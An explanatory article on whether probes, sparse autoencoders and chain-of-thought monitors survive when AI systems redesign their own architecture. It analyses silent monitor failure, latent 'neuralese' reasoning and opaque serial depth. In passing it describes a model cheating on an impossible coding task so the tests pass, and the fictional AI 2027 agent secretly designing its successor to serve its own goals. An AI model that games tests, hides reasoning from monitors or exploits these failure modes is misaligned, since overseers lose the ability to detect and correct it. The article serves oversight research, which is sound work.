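# Do interpretability and oversight tools survive when an AI system redesigns its own architecture?

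## The tools, what they read, and what a redesign can change

Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a neural network represents and computes internally. Oversight tools are a broader set of checks that people run on an AI system in use. Some examine the system's internal numbers, and others examine the text it writes. Researchers developed nearly all of these tools on the transformer, the kind of network behind almost every leading language model, and each tool works on a particular part of it. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, they could change or remove those parts.

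Here, a model's architecture means the computation it runs to produce an answer: its layers, how they connect, and what the model feeds back from one step to the next. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Self-redesign means that an AI system chooses or changes its own architecture or its successor's, whether or not a person approves each change. Nobody has reported a frontier system whose self-redesign made its overseers' tools stop working, so the evidence is indirect. The worry here is an ordinary engineering change that makes a model cheaper or faster and happens to remove whatever a tool was reading. A model that deliberately hides its reasoning is a different problem.

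### How a transformer produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of the input the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the incoming vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

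h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the same vector halfway through the layer, once attention has made its addition. The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running vector is the residual stream, and most interpretability tools read from it, because every component of the network reads from it and writes to it.

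After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process runs again on the longer text.

Within this process information can move up, to later layers, or right, to later positions. It cannot move down. Attention in layer 5 reads earlier positions only as they stood on entering layer 5, so nothing that layer 30 has worked out can reach it. The one way back is the token itself, which re-enters at the bottom of the stack on the next run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from most of the large AI companies, conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer must at some point pass through the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes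 for itself while working towards an answer. (Google DeepMind's Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure, opaque serial depth: the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step.)

Korbak and colleagues think people can understand that text by default, because training on human writing leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. Only training keeps the text legible. The architecture forces the model to do long reasoning in text, and a redesign could remove that constraint.

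### Tools that read vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal vectors, or activations. To build one that detects whether a statement is true, for example, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model, record the activation vector h at one layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that the score W·h + b separates the two groups. This is a linear probe, and its weights define a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded at that layer but not, as Barez and colleagues stress, that the model uses it. The probe will keep working after a redesign only if the vectors keep the same width, the layer keeps its place in the computation, and the property still lies along the same direction.

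An activation monitor is usually a probe that runs on a deployed model and can raise an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It takes the hidden states at one fixed layer in the middle of the model, one vector per token of the prompt, combines them into a single score, and compares the score with a threshold. The model computes those vectors anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation. The best probes matched the performance of classifiers built from whole language models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the work informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. Because the threshold is a fixed number, the scores must also stay on the same scale for the monitor to keep working. Such monitors can fail even when nobody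 changes the model. In the same paper, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. This second network represents each activation vector as a handful of active features from a large dictionary, often with four to eight times as many entries as the vector has numbers, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so that few features switch on at once. People or language models then read the passages that switch a feature on and give it a label such as "chemical substances". An SAE is specific to one location in one model, and every feature in its dictionary needs what a probe needs. The labels also do not carry over easily to a new SAE. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same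 data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so even if a new SAE reconstructs activations accurately, people may have to redo much of the labelling.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the vector from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, the lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranking first by the final layer. The lens can be applied to any model with an unembedding matrix, but it works only if the middle layers store information in roughly the format that the output layer expects. Even in ordinary transformers this is only approximately true, so a variant called the tuned lens fits a correction for each layer.

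### Tools that read text

A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system, typically another language model, that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it or send it for review. The monitor needs the important reasoning to appear in text, in words that carry their usual meanings, but it doesn't depend on the width of the model's vectors or its number of layers. According to Korbak and colleagues, the reasoning might appear in text because a transformer has to write it down on hard tasks and may tend to do so on easier ones. They consider this tendency less robust than the need to write reasoning down on hard tasks.

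A monitor's performance depends on both the monitor and what it reads. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is about to do harm, from what the monitor can see. For example, a model that explains itself faithfully in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that cannot read French.

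Their score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags) times the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it lets through). A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 80% of the innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flipping a coin gives 0.25, and flagging everything gives zero. The more familiar F1 score is unsuitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, because it changes with the rate. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case has a g-mean² of 0.98 however common misbehaviour is, but its F1 falls to about 0.66 if only one case in a hundred is misbehaviour.

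Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. Some add something to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the model's behaviour. Others use mathematics and physics problems that only a few known theorems will solve, so a correct answer shows which steps the model must have taken. In the rest, the outcome shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model cheated. They set the true negative rate to 1 for the theorem problems, which have no sound negative cases, and use an adjusted true positive rate for the hint tests. An average over the whole suite therefore mixes slightly different quantities.

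OpenAI's research summary *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Monitors did better even when they saw the chain of thought and nothing else, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. The agents were models from 2025, and every monitor was an OpenAI model, which may have made OpenAI's own agents look easier to monitor than they were. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its actions were relatively revealing and its chain of thought was the least revealing of the models tested.

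Guan and colleagues also treat the actions-only score as an estimate of how much monitoring ability would remain if models stopped reasoning in text, and the score was generally quite low. Tools that read vectors could recover some of the lost ability. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that saw only actions, at a fraction of the cost and without relying on the chain of thought. This would help if a redesign removed the text but left the vectors in a form the probes could still read.

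### Three degrees of change

The mildest change is to retrain the same architecture, which changes the weights but keeps the layers, widths and text channel. A CoT monitor can still read the same channel, although training can change what the model writes there. Probes are more vulnerable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and retested the frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer and update. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, a short further round of training, 43 to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC. After quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision, 1 to 3% did. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026)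 also found that fine-tuning degraded probes and that quantization alone produced no comparable drop. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there, but the direction that encoded it had moved.

A larger change alters the layers themselves. A designer, human or otherwise, can widen the vectors, add or remove layers, or swap attention for a different mechanism. The Mamba and RWKV families, for example, replace standard attention with a running state that the network updates token by token. Layer 12 of the old model may then have no counterpart in the new one. Duan studied only updates that kept the architecture, so that layer numbers stayed aligned. The CoT monitor can still read its text, provided that the new layers do not let the model do long reasoning between tokens. Barez and colleagues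 consider it an open question how far the methods that read vectors depend on the transformer and how far they pick up something common to neural networks in general.

The most radical change replaces the medium of reasoning. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in vectors and does not write down, and it comes in three main forms:

- A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token; *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that several groups have released such models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.
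- A model can feed its hidden state straight back in as its next input, with no token in between, a method that *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) traces to an early system called Coconut.
- A diffusion language model refines a whole canvas of tokens together over many passes, a process that *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes as iterative denoising.

These forms do not all threaten the same tools. In a looped model, the activations may pass through the same layer eight times, and a probe that worked on the first pass may not work on the eighth. Feeding the hidden state back removes the text between steps that a CoT monitor reads, although researchers can still inspect the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logit lens could turn such vectors back into meaningful words. Some diffusion models keep the draft as tokens at every pass, so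 a person could in principle read it, but others refine continuous vectors, so their intermediate drafts are not text.

### What it means for a tool to survive

In the simplest sense, a tool survives a redesign if it works as well as before without any changes. For a probe, this includes keeping the same threshold. Most frozen probes roughly met this standard after quantization, but many failed it after fine-tuning.

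A looser sense of survival is that people can rebuild the tool with an acceptable amount of effort and compute. Duan repaired probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the original probe. In a targeted set of tests, this fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing without fresh labels. The bar was fairly low, though, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. Other tools take much more compute to rebuild. Barez and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that span many layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train on a model of 9 billion parameters. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the model changes. A developer that can retrain a tool once a year may not be able to do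 it every week if an AI system revises its architecture that often.

A tool survives in the weakest sense if it fails and somebody notices. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights cannot process a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the program stops with an error and the developer knows that the monitor no longer works. Nobody is relying on the lost protection, and the developer can hold back the new model until a replacement monitor is ready.

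Silent failure falls outside all three. The tool keeps returning plausible output after it has stopped measuring what it was built to measure. A redesign that keeps the old vector width but changes what the numbers mean would cause this, because the tool could still compute a score. Duan calls the staleness of frozen probes "invisible without remeasurement", and remeasurement helps only if it measures the right thing. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC, which measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. An update that raises every score by the same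 amount pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold but leaves the ranking intact, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. A surge of false alarms tends to draw complaints. Drift in the other direction, which occurred in one of the 18 comparisons, is harder to notice because the monitor flags less than its owner intended, and a low flag rate can be mistaken for good behavior by the model.

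A CoT monitor can fail in the same way. If a new architecture lets a model do the decisive part of its reasoning in vectors while still writing fluent text, the monitor still has text to check and accurately reports nothing suspicious in it, but misses the reasoning done in vectors.

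## The argument that a search for efficiency would discard oversight unnoticed

Engineers looking for a better architecture usually try many candidates, score each one and keep the best. An AI system that redesigned its successor would probably work the same way, with more candidates and less time between rounds. The worry about oversight comes from what goes into the score:

1. Every oversight tool depends on particular properties of the architecture. A chain-of-thought monitor needs long reasoning to pass through text, and a probe needs a certain vector to keep its place and its meaning.
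2. The search ranks candidate designs by speed, by cost, or by loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors).
3. The properties that the tools need do not count in that ranking.
4. Nothing in the search therefore protects them, and a design that lacks them will win if it is faster or cheaper.
5. Some of these properties cost speed or money, so designs without them will tend to win.
6. When such a property disappears, the tool that needed it often goes on producing normal-looking output.

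If all six claims hold, a long enough search will probably end in a design that engineers cannot interpret with the old tools, even if neither they nor the AI aimed for that outcome. The people relying on those tools may not find out.

The claim that tools depend on the architecture has good support, since many frozen probes degrade even when only the weights change. We can settle whether real searches leave oversight out of the score by checking their records. The claim that readable properties reduce efficiency is more doubtful, and its truth varies by tool. Writing out reasoning plainly takes time because the model has to run once for every token, but keeping a vector at the width a probe expects may not reduce efficiency at all. If readable properties don't reduce efficiency, a weaker form of the argument still holds, in which they survive or disappear by chance.

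Automated searches have produced unreadable designs before. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart on a reprogrammable chip. The winning circuit worked, but some of the parts it needed had no connection to the path from input to output. They affected the rest of the circuit through electromagnetic coupling, which a digital wiring diagram leaves out. The score measured only how well a circuit separated the tones, so nothing limited the search to designs a person could understand from the diagram.

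### Where the argument comes from

A version of the argument was circulating on AI safety forums by 2021. It started from the observation that, in machine learning, simpler and more general designs that left more to automated optimisation kept outperforming designs people had worked out by hand. On this view, the next step would be models that reorganise their own architecture and learning rules as they run. Their structure would change faster than researchers could study it, making interpretability harder. The argument's proposer described this as something of a worst case. Critics answered that self-optimising networks might be easier to interpret than today's, because their parts would have to exchange information and would benefit from a consistent internal format. That is plausible, but a format that suits the parts of a network need not suit people, and consistency within one design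 doesn't help a tool that researchers built for the previous one.

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), a research programme that presented its first position paper at a Tokyo conference in 2025, described the dependence on architecture more generally. A substrate is a layer that people working one level up take for granted. Interpretability researchers study weights and activations and assume a fixed architecture, which in turn depends on a fixed operating system and hardware. The weights are numbers that have meaning only within an architecture. MoSSAIC concludes that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, relies on two assumptions: that the structure of networks will stay stable as they become more capable, and that this structure will keep predicting what they do. Human researchers could invalidate the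 first assumption by finding a more efficient architecture. Automated research could do so faster and more widely, and people would understand less of the result.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a fictional forecast told month by month, describes a more specific mechanism. An imaginary company, OpenBrain, uses thousands of AI researchers, and one of their breakthroughs is "neuralese", in which the model passes its residual stream back to its early layers and no longer has to write its thoughts down. The purpose is to increase bandwidth. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. *AI 2027* estimates that feeding the vector back could transmit over 1,000 times more information.

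That figure is a capacity, and much of the extra information may be of no use to the next step. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025), from the research group Aether, raises the possibility that tokens already separate the cases that matter. The switch also has a price in training. A transformer can learn to predict every word of a known sentence at the same time, but if each step needs the vector from the step before, training has to go through the sentence one token at a time. *AI 2027* offers this as a likely reason why, as far as its authors knew in April 2025, no leading company had adopted the method in its best models. They expected the balance to look much better for neuralese by April 2027, but also thought it possible that the first AIs to automate AI research would still reason in mostly faithful English. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which reuses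 some of its layers before each token but still writes out a chain of thought.)

In the story, OpenBrain's researchers know that the model now thinks in vectors instead of readable text, and they ask it to translate or fall back on their limited interpretability tools. Some probes still work and raise alarms about a later model, Agent-4, but the company cannot rule out that the alarms are false. The scenario therefore illustrates how efficiency could remove a readable medium much better than it illustrates how people could fail to notice.

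Lermen (2026) states the efficiency argument most directly in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*: an automated researcher that optimises for efficiency and capability may build and deploy reasoning methods that people cannot read. Lermen also explains why a score would leave oversight out. Capability research has clean metrics that an automated researcher can optimise against. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best public models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Properties such as honesty and not seeking power are hard even to define. Oversight tools, however, are easier to measure. A probe has a measurable accuracy, and OpenAI's g-mean² measures how well a monitor can read a model. Developers could include such numbers in the score.

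### A toy model of selection

How much the search damages oversight depends on whether readable designs tend to be slower. A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Give every candidate design an efficiency score E and a monitorability score M. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then

M = ρE + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is random noise that has nothing to do with efficiency. The search looks only at E and keeps the best of 1,000 candidates. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by E does nothing to Z, which still averages zero, so the expected monitorability of the winner is 3.24ρ.

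With ρ = 0, the expected change is zero. With ρ = −0.3, it is 3.24 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.97, and a design at that level is less monitorable than about 83% of the candidates. This shift is large even though a correlation of −0.3 means that efficiency accounts for only 9% of the variation in monitorability.

Now repeat the search. Each winner becomes the starting point for 1,000 new variants, with the same spread and the same correlation as before. With ρ = −0.3 the losses add up, to about −9.7 after ten rounds. With ρ = 0 there is no average drift, but every round still moves monitorability by a random step of about one standard deviation, and after ten rounds the typical distance from the start is √10 ≈ 3.2. Suppose a tool stops working once monitorability is two standard deviations below where it began:

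| Correlation | Expected change, 1 round | Expected change, 10 rounds | Chance the tool is broken after 1 round | Chance the tool is broken after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 26% |
| ρ = −0.3 | −0.97 | −9.7 | 14% | 99% |

So even if efficiency and monitorability are unrelated, about a quarter of these ten-round searches end with a broken tool. About as many end with a design that is much easier to monitor than the original.

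Real searches would differ from this in at least two ways. Gains usually shrink as designs approach their limits, which would slow the drift. But the case of ρ = 0 understates how much frozen tools would degrade. It assumes that a random change is as likely to help a tool as to hurt it, but people fitted the tool to the starting design, so almost any change to what it reads will make it worse.

The sign of ρ matters more than either of these. At ρ = +0.3, the same search would raise monitorability by 0.97 in each round, even if nobody had made that a goal. Several objections to the argument amount to reasons to expect ρ to be near or above zero. A developer could also require a minimum level of M, at the expense of some efficiency.

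### Why people might not notice

A probe returns a score for any vector of the right width, so it will still produce scores after a redesign has made them meaningless, and even the number of alarms may barely change. Suppose a probe screens a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it raises about 10,090 alarms. After a redesign, the direction it reads no longer carries any information about danger, but the scores happen to cover the same range as before. The probe now flags 1% of all requests, which makes 10,000 alarms, and on average catches one dangerous request. Detection has fallen from 90% to 1%, but the number of alarms has dropped by less than 1%, which is within ordinary variation. Someone watching only the total would therefore miss a failure that checking every alarm would reveal.

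A short or empty chain of thought is just as ambiguous. Models write little on easy tasks, so when a text monitor finds nothing suspicious in three lines, it may be right, or the model may have done its reasoning in internal vectors that the monitor can't read. Shorter traces also save money, so the people running the search could easily welcome them as progress.

Automation may also leave fewer people able to spot the change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies could employ fewer human researchers, and that those who remain could lose the ground-level knowledge of their systems needed to identify errors. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about 10¹² tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time staff can read about 10⁸ words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. People also tend to stop double-checking an automated process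 once its first few results turn out fine.

Outsiders might not be able to help. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected developers to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal or government use. One professor predicted that companies would try to remove people from the research loop once people became the bottleneck. The sample is small, and the 25 who agreed to talk, out of 182 invited, may take the prospect of automated AI research more seriously than their colleagues do.

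So far the loss of oversight has been accidental, with no model trying to hide. An efficient but unreadable design is just as unreadable during a test, so a developer who runs the old probe on labelled examples will see its accuracy collapse. A model that hides on purpose may recognise the test and behave differently. In the toy model, deliberate hiding would amount to selecting for low M directly, which would shift M by the full −3.24 in one round. MoSSAIC and *AI 2027* both move from architectural change to deliberate evasion. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Routine retesting could catch the accidental loss but would be much weaker protection against Agent-4.

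### Reasons a search might keep readable designs

Engineers need systems they can debug. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, visible reasoning helps companies and their customers work out why a model isn't following instructions, and companies also use it to detect misuse and to train models to refuse harmful requests. A reader's comment on the piece adds that a model could learn from its visible reasoning by rereading it to find the step where it went wrong, inserting a correction and training on the improved version. This might be much harder if the model reasoned in vectors. An AI engineer would have the same reasons as a human one to keep reasoning readable. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If they are right, human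 engineers will keep choosing designs and wanting to understand them.

This gives text an advantage that a crude efficiency score would miss, at least until the lack of it began to slow the research down. But the need for debugging protects only the tools that debugging uses. Engineers looking for a bug that makes a model slow or inaccurate don't need a deception probe and wouldn't miss it. They also don't always need to understand a design to improve it. Thompson's circuit got better from one generation to the next without anyone following how it worked. And if vector reasoning turned out to be much more capable, *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would give it up for long for safety. In the more hopeful of the two endings to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does give it up. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes a model called Safer-1 that thinks in English, so that staff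 can read its reasoning and see which of their intended principles the training instilled. Its successor, Safer-2, keeps the same architecture. In that ending, the company makes readability a requirement instead of leaving it to the search.

Another objection, from Salib (2024) in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, is that a capable AI would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor. Copying its programmed objective into the successor would not be enough, because the goals an AI learns in training can differ from that objective. An AI built to make paperclips might have come to care about collecting steel, while a successor with the same objective might discover that aluminium is cheaper. To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to locate them in its own network and check for them in the new one, which would require solving much of interpretability. It would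 therefore have good reason to avoid an architecture it could not inspect.

An AI that redesigns itself might still keep tools that only it can use. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes great progress in interpretability and rewrites much of its own network as code, which is readable in principle but "very long and arcane". The result is Agent-5, and the humans at OpenBrain are no better able to check it. An explanation that only a superhuman reader can follow is no use to a human overseer, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The objection also assumes a system that has goals and understands the threat to them. Salib thinks that AIs will probably recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, but a search program that ranks designs by speed doesn't take its successor's goals into account. Some changes that look harmless to the AI, such as widening a vector, would also break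 a probe.

Language may also be a good medium to think in. *13 Arguments* points out that nearly all the available training data spells out its reasoning in words, and no comparable store of vector reasoning exists. A model also has to produce emails and code, so thinking in a very different internal format would require an extra translation step. Separate words may also make errors easier to catch and correct than a continuous vector does, since a small disturbance to a vector can carry over into the next step. Language could therefore be a local optimum, where every small change away from it makes the model worse even if a very different format would be better. A search that changes one thing at a time would then keep language.

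Larger changes could still move a system away from reasoning in text, particularly if an AI system redesigned the architecture and the training together. Having to train one token at a time is also less of a disadvantage as developers shift compute to post-training, the later phase in which a model typically learns from feedback on whole answers. *13 Arguments* estimates that until about 2025 companies used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 that year seemed to imply that the two were equal. A system could also keep reasoning in language that people can no longer read. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* imagines a capabilities researcher complaining about the compute used on words like "the" and "is", and a search for shorter traces might start by dropping those words and end in a private shorthand. *13 Arguments*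 does not reach a confident view, but it is slightly more optimistic than a prediction market that, at the time, gave a 47% chance that early transformative AIs would reason mainly in text.

Finally, people can rebuild their tools. New probes recovered nearly all the lost performance in Duan's tests, and AI systems could do much of the rebuilding. The shortage of metrics that worries Lermen is less of an obstacle here, because an automated researcher can work towards higher accuracy on labelled examples. A company that retrained and retested its probes after every redesign would have a good answer to much of the argument. It would need enough time between redesigns and labelled examples that still suit the new model. The new activations would also have to contain the property being probed for, in a form a probe can find. Duan changed only the weights, so those results don't show how often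 this would be true of a new architecture. Text monitors are harder to replace, because once the reasoning has moved into vectors, researchers would have to start again from the activations.

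## Measuring how much a model can compute between readable steps

Before paying to train a new architecture, a developer would want to know how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down. Counting layers gives a rough idea, but a redesign can make it unclear what counts as a layer. A normalisation step could be its own layer or part of the next one, and an attention module performs more operations in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting elementary operations instead of layers. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between readable steps.

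### From circuits to opaque serial depth

The definition comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and hardware a computation needs. A neural network can be described as a circuit, in which numbers travel along wires and gates perform simple operations on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, and gates that apply a function to one number, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would also be the time the circuit took to run. A circuit can have billions of gates side by side and still be shallow. Transformers are shallow in this sense because they do a huge amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence before each token.

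Many different circuits compute the same function, and a badly designed one may be much deeper than necessary. The definition therefore uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size poly(S) of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ],

where f is the function the network computes and S is its number of parameters. The condition poly(S) means that the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of S.

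Without that size limit, lookup tables would make the measure understate the depth of some models' reasoning. Any function of n input numbers can in theory be written as a table that lists the correct output for every possible input. The table would need exponentially many gates, but its depth would be only about n. If a model reasoned in vectors for long enough to be deeper than its table, the definition would assign it the table's depth and ignore the rest of the reasoning. The limit hardly matters for current transformers, because their inputs contain far more numbers than the network has steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other artificial shortcuts might fit within the limit, and suggest that experts should consider only "natural" circuits when making practical decisions.

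Readable text comes in at the next stage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues join the model's runs, one per token, into one large circuit, with the output of each run feeding the next, and mark the points that people can read. For each readable point u, they take the depth of the function f_u that computes it from other readable points. Opaque serial depth is the largest of these values:

Opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u).

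In an ordinary transformer, every token is a readable point, so the tokens divide the large circuit into single runs of the model. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs 10,000 runs in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is that of one run. This makes precise Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model must write out its reasoning for any task that needs a longer chain of operations than one run provides.

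Such tasks very probably exist. If widely believed conjectures are true, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time can't be solved by a shallow circuit of reasonable size. One of these problems is a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But the theory only describes how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular act of sabotage would take more steps than a particular model has.

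### Counting the steps in a real model

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network as its engineers built it is already such a circuit. Most of the work in calculating its depth is counting the rounds of addition in its sums. A gate takes at most two inputs, so n numbers are added in pairs, then the results are added in pairs, and so on, which takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

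Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

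The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Neurons in the same layer compute in parallel, so widening a layer adds little to the total. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, both sums would take three rounds instead of two, and the total would be 11.

The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them attention covers a window of only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole context of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, which is 181 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token, the final normalisation and the output scores add another 48. The upper bound is therefore

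22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

The model with 27 billion parameters has a depth of 11,662. It has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller model but is only 2.6 times as deep, and most of the added depth comes from having 62 layers instead of 26.

These calculations can take several hours by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does them in seconds, although its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some ways of merging steps. The program needs only the architecture, not trained weights, so an automated search could run it on every candidate design and include the result in the score. It might not work on a really new design, though, since somebody has to supply a formula for any operation it doesn't yet support.

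### How depth grows in other architectures

The growth rates below use L for the number of layers, D for the width of the vectors and T for the number of tokens. O(L) means depth grows at most in proportion to L. The last column evaluates each expression for the smallest Gemma 3 model (L = 26, D = 1,152, T = 32,768). It leaves out constant factors, which differ between architectures, so it gives only a rough idea of relative size.

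| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 676 |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | about 361,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning for T_cot steps | O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)) | 676,000 if T_cot = 1,000 |
| Persistent black-box memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | None |

In a transformer, the longest unreadable path goes once through the L layers. The slowest operations within a layer are sums. Sums over the D numbers in a vector take log D rounds, and attention's sums over T positions take log T rounds.

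In a recurrent network, an unreadable path can go up to the next layer or sideways to the next token through the running state. It has at most L steps up and T steps sideways, and each step involves sums that take log D rounds. The state passes from token to token without becoming text, so the path's maximum depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Some recurrent networks are much shallower than this. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematically equivalent calculation lets Mamba process tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. This calculation adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. Since depth is measured by the shallowest circuit, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The same is true of the DeltaNet layers in Kimi-K3, with a somewhat larger factor. The label "recurrent"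 is therefore a poor guide to a design's depth.

With continuous latent reasoning, as in Coconut, no token separates one run from the next. All T_cot runs form a single path, so the total depth is the depth of one run times the number of steps. A model the size of the smallest Gemma 3 that reasoned this way for 1,000 steps would have a depth of about 4.5 million. This assumes that people can't read the vectors passed between runs.

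Persistent black-box memory is a store of vectors that outlasts a single conversation. A model can read an entry, process it further and write it back, and each cycle adds to the depth. L, T and D don't limit the number of cycles, so they can't limit the depth. A developer could count the writes instead, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the resulting bound to be too high to offer any assurance. Memory that people can read, such as written notes, doesn't add to the depth.

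### What looping does to the number

Of the 4,490 steps in the smallest Gemma 3 model, 4,442 are inside the stack of layers and 48 are outside it. If engineers turned it into a looped transformer that ran the whole stack k times before each token, the depth would be

48 + 4,442k,

which is 8,932 for two loops and 17,816 for four. With two loops this hypothetical model would be slightly deeper than the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters (8,754), and with four it would be much deeper than the one with 27 billion. It would still have only 1 billion parameters, because the loops reuse the same weights.

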